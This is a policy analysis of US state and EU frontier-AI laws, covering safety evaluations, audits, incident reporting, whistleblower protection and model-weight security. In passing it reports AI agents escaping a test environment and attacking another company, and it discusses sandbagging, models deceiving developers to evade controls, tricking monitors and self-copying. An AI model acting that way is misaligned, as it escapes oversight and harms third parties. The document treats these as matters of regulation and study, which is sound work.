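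The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, which had been in force for ten months. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the state never needed a special AI law to punish misleading safety claims. The older laws also let Bonta seek more than a fine, and he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted documents. If that is true, an attorney general who has to ask for information after an attack may struggle to get it, and regular reporting duties serve a purpose that general consumer law cannot.

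### What an evaluation can show

A safety framework usually rests on an if-then rule. If evaluations show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company should pause.

An evaluation gives much stronger evidence when it finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. When testers get a model to find an unknown flaw in a server and break in, they have shown that it can. Testers who find nothing may have written poor prompts, had too little time, or left out tools that an attacker would add. Better supporting software can also make an unchanged model more capable after release. The model might conceal its abilities during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. A negative result therefore shows only that particular testers, working with particular tools, did not find the danger they looked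 for.

They may not have looked for the right danger, either. Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

A test also cannot determine whether a company should release a model, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk, and many relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The simplest argument for release is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Once tests show that the model has it, the company must argue either that its safeguards will hold or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Both claims are harder to establish with a test, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for preventing loss of control consisted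 mostly of open research questions.

Testing can also do damage itself, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from the models it experiments with. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities without rules on containment could therefore add to the risk.

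The three state laws require no particular test. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, along with their results. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it may lawfully report that none did. Publishing results is still useful because independent researchers can criticise weak methods, and a company that reported a dangerous ability in one model has to explain why that ability no longer concerns it in the next.

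### An audit of the plan or an audit of the risk

An evaluator examines a model, while an auditor under SB 315 examines a company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, which requires the company to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have the authority to do their job. The lead auditor signs the result.

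The part about internal controls may be the most useful. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. An outsider who asks every year who can overrule a release date is asking about an area where many companies have promised nothing.

Audits under SB 315 are limited because they check a company against a plan that it wrote itself, whereas financial audits check accounts against rules that the company did not write. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told the Springfield Business Journal (2026) that a company can keep every promise in its plan, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous. He called the law a huge step forward and, as the next step, wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models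 are ready for release.

An audit against an outside standard would test whether the company's thresholds are low enough and its safeguards strong enough. Failing it would mean that the public is in danger, whereas failing an audit under SB 315 means that the company did not do what it said it would. But somebody must first write the standard, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the Illinois law, concedes that safety benchmarks are still contested. That is a fair reason to begin with compliance audits, although in the meantime they do not protect against a company whose plan is poor.

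Vague plans weaken even a modest audit, because nobody can check a line like "we may also solicit external expert input", which NYU Stern quotes. NYU Stern recommends that states eventually set substantive standards for frameworks. In the meantime, it suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

The auditor is also not fully independent. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for the same contract next year. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy online.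 The attorney general also gets the redacted copy, but no finding obliges the developer to withdraw a model.

### Why SB 315 passed almost unanimously

The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), with Republicans casting all five opposing votes. Their party did not campaign against the law, which the Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) summarized as setting standards for safety, transparency and accountability for leading AI companies.

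Supporters had different reasons. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were already real, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker emphasised accountability and criticised special interests that profit from having no rules. Reports of incidents and internal risk go to an agency that handles both emergencies and homeland security, which suits anyone whose main concern is attacks.

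OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, SB 315. OpenAI's representative told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could create a "de facto national direction of travel" if their rules matched. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. For a company that already has to comply with SB 53, a near copy in Illinois costs little and is much better than a different law in every state. SB 315 also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models and gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

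The audit requirement was the main new burden, and the industry disagreed over it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, three other trade groups, called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards.

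The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to train auditors, and that the duty will create demand for them. It added that checking a company against its own framework is a fairly modest task. This last point answers TechNet only in part, because deciding whether a company has "substantially complied" with a plan to act "as appropriate" is subjective, as TechNet feared. But companies can remove most of that subjectivity by writing plans with measurable commitments. The modest task also helps explain why the clause survived, since the audit was acceptable partly because it does not assess whether a model is safe.

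The ethics camp got the least out of the text, which covers only catastrophic risks. Still, its members have long wanted a yearly outside audit, and Illinois has now established the principle. Some groups concerned with ordinary economic harms evidently think such laws are worthwhile anyway. The California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, as a sponsor of SB 53, along with Encode and the Secure AI Project.

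The narrow scope of SB 315 also makes it doubtful that the law is no-regret in the strict sense, which excludes the value of preventing catastrophes. The remaining benefits are better protection for trade secrets and against cyberattacks, more trust from customers, and a new profession of AI auditors who could later examine other risks. These are real but hard to measure. The costs are probably small, since they fall on a few companies with revenues above $500 million, most of which already do much of what the law requires. A near-unanimous vote for such a law is good evidence that legislators will accept cheap duties, but much weaker evidence that they would accept expensive ones.

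The audit clause may also be the most vulnerable part of Illinois's SB 315. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, which makes it harder for a company to avoid audits by following a weaker federal rule. Congress could still override the clause. Wilson Sonsini judged in July 2026 that the audit requirement might make SB 315 more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two laws, neither of which the federal government had yet challenged.

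## How do incident reports and whistleblower protections work, and for whom?

Published plans and yearly audits depend mostly on what a company writes about itself. Governments can also learn about problems by requiring companies to report incidents soon after they happen, or by protecting employees who report something their company has kept quiet. Few people object to either idea in general. The disputes are over wording, because changing one definition can shift most of the benefit from one constituency to another.

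### Choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine US industries where incident reporting is routine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Designers of such a system must decide what it is for, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens after a report is made. Wei and Heim did not calculate whether reporting is worth its cost or ask which political camp each choice would suit, though most of the choices suit one camp better than the others.

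Incident reporting can be meant to help people learn from failures or to hold companies accountable for them. Few systems manage both, since a company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes. Industry prefers learning, while the ethics camp prefers accountability.

Aviation has the most admired system for learning from incidents. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US railways copied it, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of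 aviation's other programmes. For the same reasons, the voluntary hub that Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed to Congress would probably attract few reports.

The evidence for mandatory reporting is better. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. This benefit passes the no-regret test because it has nothing to do with catastrophe. But it came from laws about ordinary harm to consumers, and a law that covers only extreme events cannot be expected to produce it.

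Which types of incident are covered matters most to the ethics camp. Safety incidents are harms that a system does to people, security incidents are attacks on the system, and rights incidents include discrimination and breaches of civil liberties. Most safety reporting systems have no place for rights incidents, because in the past people, not machines, caused them. Governments can also choose other categories. China's rules on generative AI, for example, require companies to report "illegal content". Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposal to the British government, noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. It suggested that the government start by reporting failures in its own use of AI, such as wrongly refused benefits.

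Near misses matter most to people concerned about catastrophic risk, because a society can learn from ordinary accidents as they happen but can't wait for a disaster that kills thousands before learning how to prevent one. Near misses are also far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. But mandatory reporting systems tend to cover only serious harm, and near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Companies that avoid putting dangers in writing have a strong reason to keep it voluntary.

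The camps disagree about both deadlines and secrecy, but along different lines. Emergency and security officials want reports quickly, while a company wants time to establish the facts. A short first report that the company can amend later gives both sides most of what they want. Secrecy encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. But secrecy also keeps the reports from the journalists, researchers and victims on whom the ethics camp relies.

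The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### What the laws require companies to report

The three US state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way, but they set different reporting deadlines and send the reports to different recipients. In the EU, the reporting duty comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

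| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
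| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline in the article |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | The same | The same | Serious incident |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The next two count only if they result in death or injury: unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights, and loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

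Only the last kind requires no harm, so it is the only near miss that companies must report. A foreign government's theft of a complete model, which is the security camp's main fear, is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to an injury. Ethics groups get even less, because a biased hiring system fits none of the four descriptions.

Both states' bills originally defined incidents more broadly. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns, one of which limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that New York's legislature first passed covered stolen or escaped weights, the critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without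 a user's request. Each counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's list. The negotiations in both states therefore removed from the definition most near misses, the part of incident reporting that does most to prevent catastrophe.

Fast reporting deadlines survived better. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period when a company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation. California's 15 days run from discovery, which leaves more room for argument about when the company knew. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar 72-hour rule in Illinois, where reports go to the attorney general as well as to emergency officials.

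Who receives an incident report affects how it can be used. An earlier version of SB 53 sent reports to California's attorney general, who can sue. The final version sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which can coordinate a response but has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. In Wei and Heim's terms, the state moved away from accountability. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security.

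California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Each must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York, and Illinois must do the same from 2029. The summaries can leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Members of the public can also file reports, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential portal for them, but officials don't have to review what they send.

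### The dispute over the EU's definition

The EU's definition includes harms that the state laws leave out. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies. The definition also covers unlawful discrimination, at least on its face, which gives ethics groups something that no US state law in this field offers.

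Wei and Heim call the definition somewhat ambiguous. "Leads to" suggests that the harm must already have happened, and on that reading companies would not have to report an AI agent that escapes its test environment but damages nothing. On a broader reading, "indirectly" covers long chains of cause and effect, and companies might have to report harms they barely contributed to. The definition also concerns AI systems, which are finished products, while Article 55 binds the companies that make the underlying models. If an employer uses a biased screening tool that another firm built on a developer's model, the text leaves unclear whether the developer has to report the harm.

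The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, resolves some of this. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself, neither of which is on the Act's own list. A company that has not signed the code could therefore argue that it has no duty to report a theft that has harmed nobody.

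### The break-ins of summer 2026

When AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, California's SB 53 was in effect, but New York's and Illinois's reporting duties were not. SB 53 clearly covered OpenAI. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and described OpenAI as the only large one.

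Even so, SB 53 probably did not require a report. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only when someone is killed or injured, and nothing suggests that this computer break-in hurt anyone. The clause on harm from a catastrophic risk presumably requires harm on the scale in the law's definition, which leaves only the clause on deception. If the agents tricked OpenAI's monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company had 15 days to report. If they used an unguarded way out, they may have deceived nobody. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, but that exemption would probably not cover a test of hacking skill.

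The same event would have been much easier to classify under New York's original bill. Agents that leave an isolated environment and attack another company are acting beyond what a user requested, and the isolation has plainly failed. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but it would have had a hard time winning that argument.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the European market, and these models were experimental. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better than anything in SB 53 does, though a company could still dispute whether it covers a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

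Californians cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential. The first yearly summary may not help much either. The law covers so few companies that almost any detail would identify the one involved, so officials have a reason to publish very little. The attack might also appear in the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but those are confidential too.

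The public instead learned about the attack from OpenAI's own reports, METR's evidence to Congress and the attorney general's lawsuit. The main catastrophe-related reason for incident reporting is early warning, and a warning system should catch events like an escape from a test environment. A defender of SB 53 could reasonably reply that an emergency office's job is to hear about threats to life, and that this attack was not one. But Mackenzie Arnold's call for mandatory reports would accomplish little if legislators copied SB 53's definition.

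### Who can report a danger

If OpenAI staff had good reason to think that the company owed the state a report and had not made one, California law would protect them for telling the authorities. The state's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Each duty in SB 53 therefore adds a kind of breach that staff can report with legal protection, including a false public statement about safety or a failure to follow the company's own framework. A vague framework weakens this protection, because an employee would struggle to show that the company had broken a promise to "consider" something.

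SB 53 adds a second protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate. The act does not expressly protect reports to the press.

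It is unclear which employees the protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI thinks they could cover a large share of a laboratory's staff or only its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Legislators removed contractors from the bill while narrowing it to satisfy opponents. Staff of outside evaluation firms are also unprotected, which is a problem for a system that increasingly relies on outside testers.

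The employee's right to sue is a stronger remedy than the Labor Commissioner's fine, which is limited to $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large developer. According to the text on FindLaw, once the employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy before trial, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's lawyers.

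Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. However, if few people have access to the channel, a company could probably guess who wrote many of the reports.

The other laws, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, differ on nearly every point:

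| | Who has protection | What they can report | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees, and other staff for breaches of law | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of law | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covered employees | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of the act | No private right to sue under the act |
| New York | Nobody under the RAISE Act; workers under general labour law | Under labour law, breaches of law and substantial dangers to public health or safety | Lawsuit under labour law |
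| Proposed federal act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, dangers that a company fails to address, and weaknesses that could allow theft of AI technology | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU law | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and relatives who might suffer for the report | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Compensation, with the burden of proof on the employer |

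The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, whereas SB 53 has one. But New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of serious harm to even one person. An engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco, where far more engineers work.

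The federal bill would serve more constituencies than any of the state clauses. Its protection for reports about possible theft is for the security camp. Its protection for reports about dangers that a company fails to address helps people who fear catastrophe. That provision sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could also cover a product that is harming individual users. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration. Industry would lose the two limits it gained in California, the threshold and the exemption for contractors.

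### Lawful but dangerous conduct

A company that follows a weak framework and describes it accurately may not be breaking any law when it releases a dangerous model, even if its own scientists consider the safeguards useless. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were still unregulated.

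Whistleblower laws usually require a breach, for good reasons. A breach gives a judge a standard for assessing the report, while an employee who predicts a disaster may just disagree with a decision that managers made carefully. Companies also fear that employees who lose an internal argument will take trade secrets outside. SB 53 protects only staff who work on these risks, which should at least mean that reports come from people who understand the risks.

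SB 53 also ties this protection to its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report, and that hundreds of separate deaths might not qualify. The definition also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs. The institute worries more that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether a new and uncertain risk meets the threshold, and would lose their protection if they had no reasonable basis for thinking it does. The threshold makes sense for deciding which companies to regulate, but it is a poor way to decide which employees to protect when they report a risk.

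The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but it does not generally cover lawful dangers. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that releases a model with useless safeguards may be breaking the law in the EU but not in California. The directive also protects people who go public when there is an imminent danger to the public, which SB 53 does not expressly do.

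Even when the law protects a report about lawful conduct, someone needs the authority to act on it. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and the Institute for Law & AI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks. Reports that covered employees made to the attorney general during 2026 are exempt from the state's public-records law, and his first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027.

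## Who gains from protecting model weights?

Weight security reduces risk directly, unlike reports and audits, because a thief who fails to copy a model cannot misuse it. It has powerful backers in industry and the security services, but they want different amounts of it. The developers, who would pay for it, have the least reason to go beyond a moderate level.

### What a thief gets

The weights of a frontier model are the numbers set during training. They fill terabytes of storage and are the product of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and research. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation that works on national security, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that spending and needs only the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and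 some computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Some of a developer's safeguards are separate from the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests, checks on customers, and logs that reveal suspicious use. A thief who runs the model on other computers avoids all of these. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could remove such safeguards and distribute the unconstrained model at scale.

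When weights are stolen, the developer also loses the ability to end the misuse. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors could use the model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own report on the security blog ai.rud.is. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

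### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The research team interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in. They described five security levels (SLs), each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

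| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, logs of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled staff | Access only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
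| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world except for models serving customers, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a top priority. RAND offered the lists as guidance and did not say which models need which level, so a legislature that adopted the scale would still have to decide that.

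In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of detailed requirements and aims to keep their burden on productivity as low as possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said that protection against the strongest states could take many years.

### Where the leading developers stand

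On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

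That objection to the exact placement is fair, but Anthropic's own account is similar. Its August 2026 risk report says that its protections do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. Since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, "just below" seems about right. The report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. As ai.rud.is noted, the public version redacts caveats to six of them without identifying which six. The same class of protection covers Model 2, which Anthropic has not released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought its theft would be extremely bad.

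The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some other developers had made no public commitment on weight security. It also found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

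### What industry, the security camp and the catastrophe camp want

Weights are a trade secret for AI companies, which lose their investment if a competitor obtains a copy. But guarding the weights protects only part of a company's lead. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency warned about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Research know-how is even harder to contain because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, an employee can pass some of it on in a brief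 conversation. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive by comparison as developers close off distillation.

The security camp wants to keep models from rival states, and the value of doing so depends on how far ahead the victim is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase years of advantage. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If he is right, a theft would gain China months rather than years.

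Protecting model weights for even a few months can matter a great deal. Anthropic delayed general access to its Mythos models while it worked with others to secure critical software through Project Glasswing. A state that stole such a model during the delay could exploit flaws before anyone had fixed them.

Advocates of catastrophe prevention care about the same delay, but they also worry that nobody could recall a stolen copy of a dangerous model, even with the legal power to withdraw it. Some of the controls, such as limits on outgoing data, would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the company. Another reason to protect weights is to make treaties verifiable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could monitor the use of a powerful model only if its weights stayed in a few known data centres, with security that another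 country could check. However, this camp doesn't regard theft as the whole problem. thezvi complained that good weight security would do nothing about loss of control or the concentration of power in the company that holds the model.

### The conflict with open weights

The ethics camp has reasons both to support and to oppose protecting weights. Stolen copies without safeguards would help people commit fraud and harassment. But researchers who look for bias or hidden flaws can learn more from a model's weights than from its answers, and RAND's SL4 includes measures to prevent access by third parties. Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge what a company says about its model.

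Officials may go beyond preventing theft and restrict who can use a model. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as CSIS recorded. Such a rule keeps out foreign academics as well as foreign spies, and it is an early sign of the drift toward national security that worries many ethics groups.

The sharpest dispute concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Strictly speaking, weight security does not forbid this. RAND excluded published models from its analysis because there is no point in guarding a file that everyone already has. But if a model is so dangerous that a thief must not have it, its developer should not publish it either. A state that set a security standard for such models would in effect be deciding which ones may be open.

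*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two letters from summer 2026: an open letter from supporters of open-weight models on the models' importance, and another calling for control over the pace of AI development. Anthropic has tried to take a middle position. It says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Most of the ethics camp could probably accept that statement, but it doesn't specify who decides which capabilities are dangerous, and a developer that sells access to closed models has an obvious interest in who decides.

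Open release also limits what security can achieve. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is narrowing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). According to the ai.rud.is blog, the freely available model GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is correct, a thief who wants a hacking tool gains little by stealing Mythos. The harm from a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best free one, so protection is worth most for the newest models and loses value within months.

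### What the law requires and what SL4 would demand

The three state laws let each developer set its own level of protection in its safety framework, so a company that accurately described SL2 protection for its most capable model would comply. They also don't require a company to report a theft unless it leads to death or injury. CSIS found security measures in eight of the nine regimes it compared, all but Anthropic's proposal, so there is broad agreement that the law should cover security but very little on how much is enough.

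Companies' own plans do not fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer that promised to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" its tests showed a model was proficient at specified dangerous tasks. But RAND warns that some of the measures for SL5 may take years to put in place. A developer that waits for the test result would have the dangerous model long before the protection.

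The burden of these precautions explains much of the reluctance. RAND did not estimate what each level would cost, but it described SL4 as requiring far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. A company at SL4 would ban unauthorised devices, vet its investors, and let its security team overrule other departments. At SL5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or infeasible. Slower research is probably the largest drawback for a company in a close race, and it affects only the companies that take the precautions.

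### Does commercial interest bring enough security?

The case for leaving the protection of model weights to the market is stronger than the market case for any of the other measures. A developer owns its weights, loses money if someone steals them, and knows its own systems better than any regulator. Winter and Bullock recommend only voluntary standards for securing weights, although they argue that markets handle threats to national security poorly. The market case is weakened because the developer bears only part of the damage from a theft.

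Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost a developer $3 billion in lost sales. Moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by criminals or staff from 15 to 3 percent. The company would avoid an average of $360 million a year in losses (12 percent of $3 billion), so it would pay for SL3 even if no law required it.

Moving on to SL4 costs $600 million a year, mostly in slower research, and cuts the yearly chance of theft by a state from 10 to 2 percent. The benefit is now 8 percent of the loss, and it depends on whose losses count:

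| Losses counted (invented figures) | Loss from one theft | Average yearly benefit of SL4 | Worth $600 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | $3 billion | $240 million | No |
| Plus $2 billion of ordinary harm to others, such as cyberattacks | $5 billion | $400 million | No |
| Plus $7 billion of ordinary harm to others instead | $10 billion | $800 million | Yes |
| Plus $2 billion of ordinary harm and a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe | $10 billion | $800 million | Yes |

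SL4 breaks even when a theft costs society $7.5 billion. Someone who thinks the ordinary harm to other people would exceed $4.5 billion should want SL4 even if they rule out catastrophe, so for them it is a no-regret measure. Someone who puts the ordinary harm at $2 billion should want it only as insurance against catastrophe. The company declines to adopt SL4 in either case. The example favors SL4 by counting all of the company's lost sales as a loss to society, although some customers might gain from a cheaper copy.

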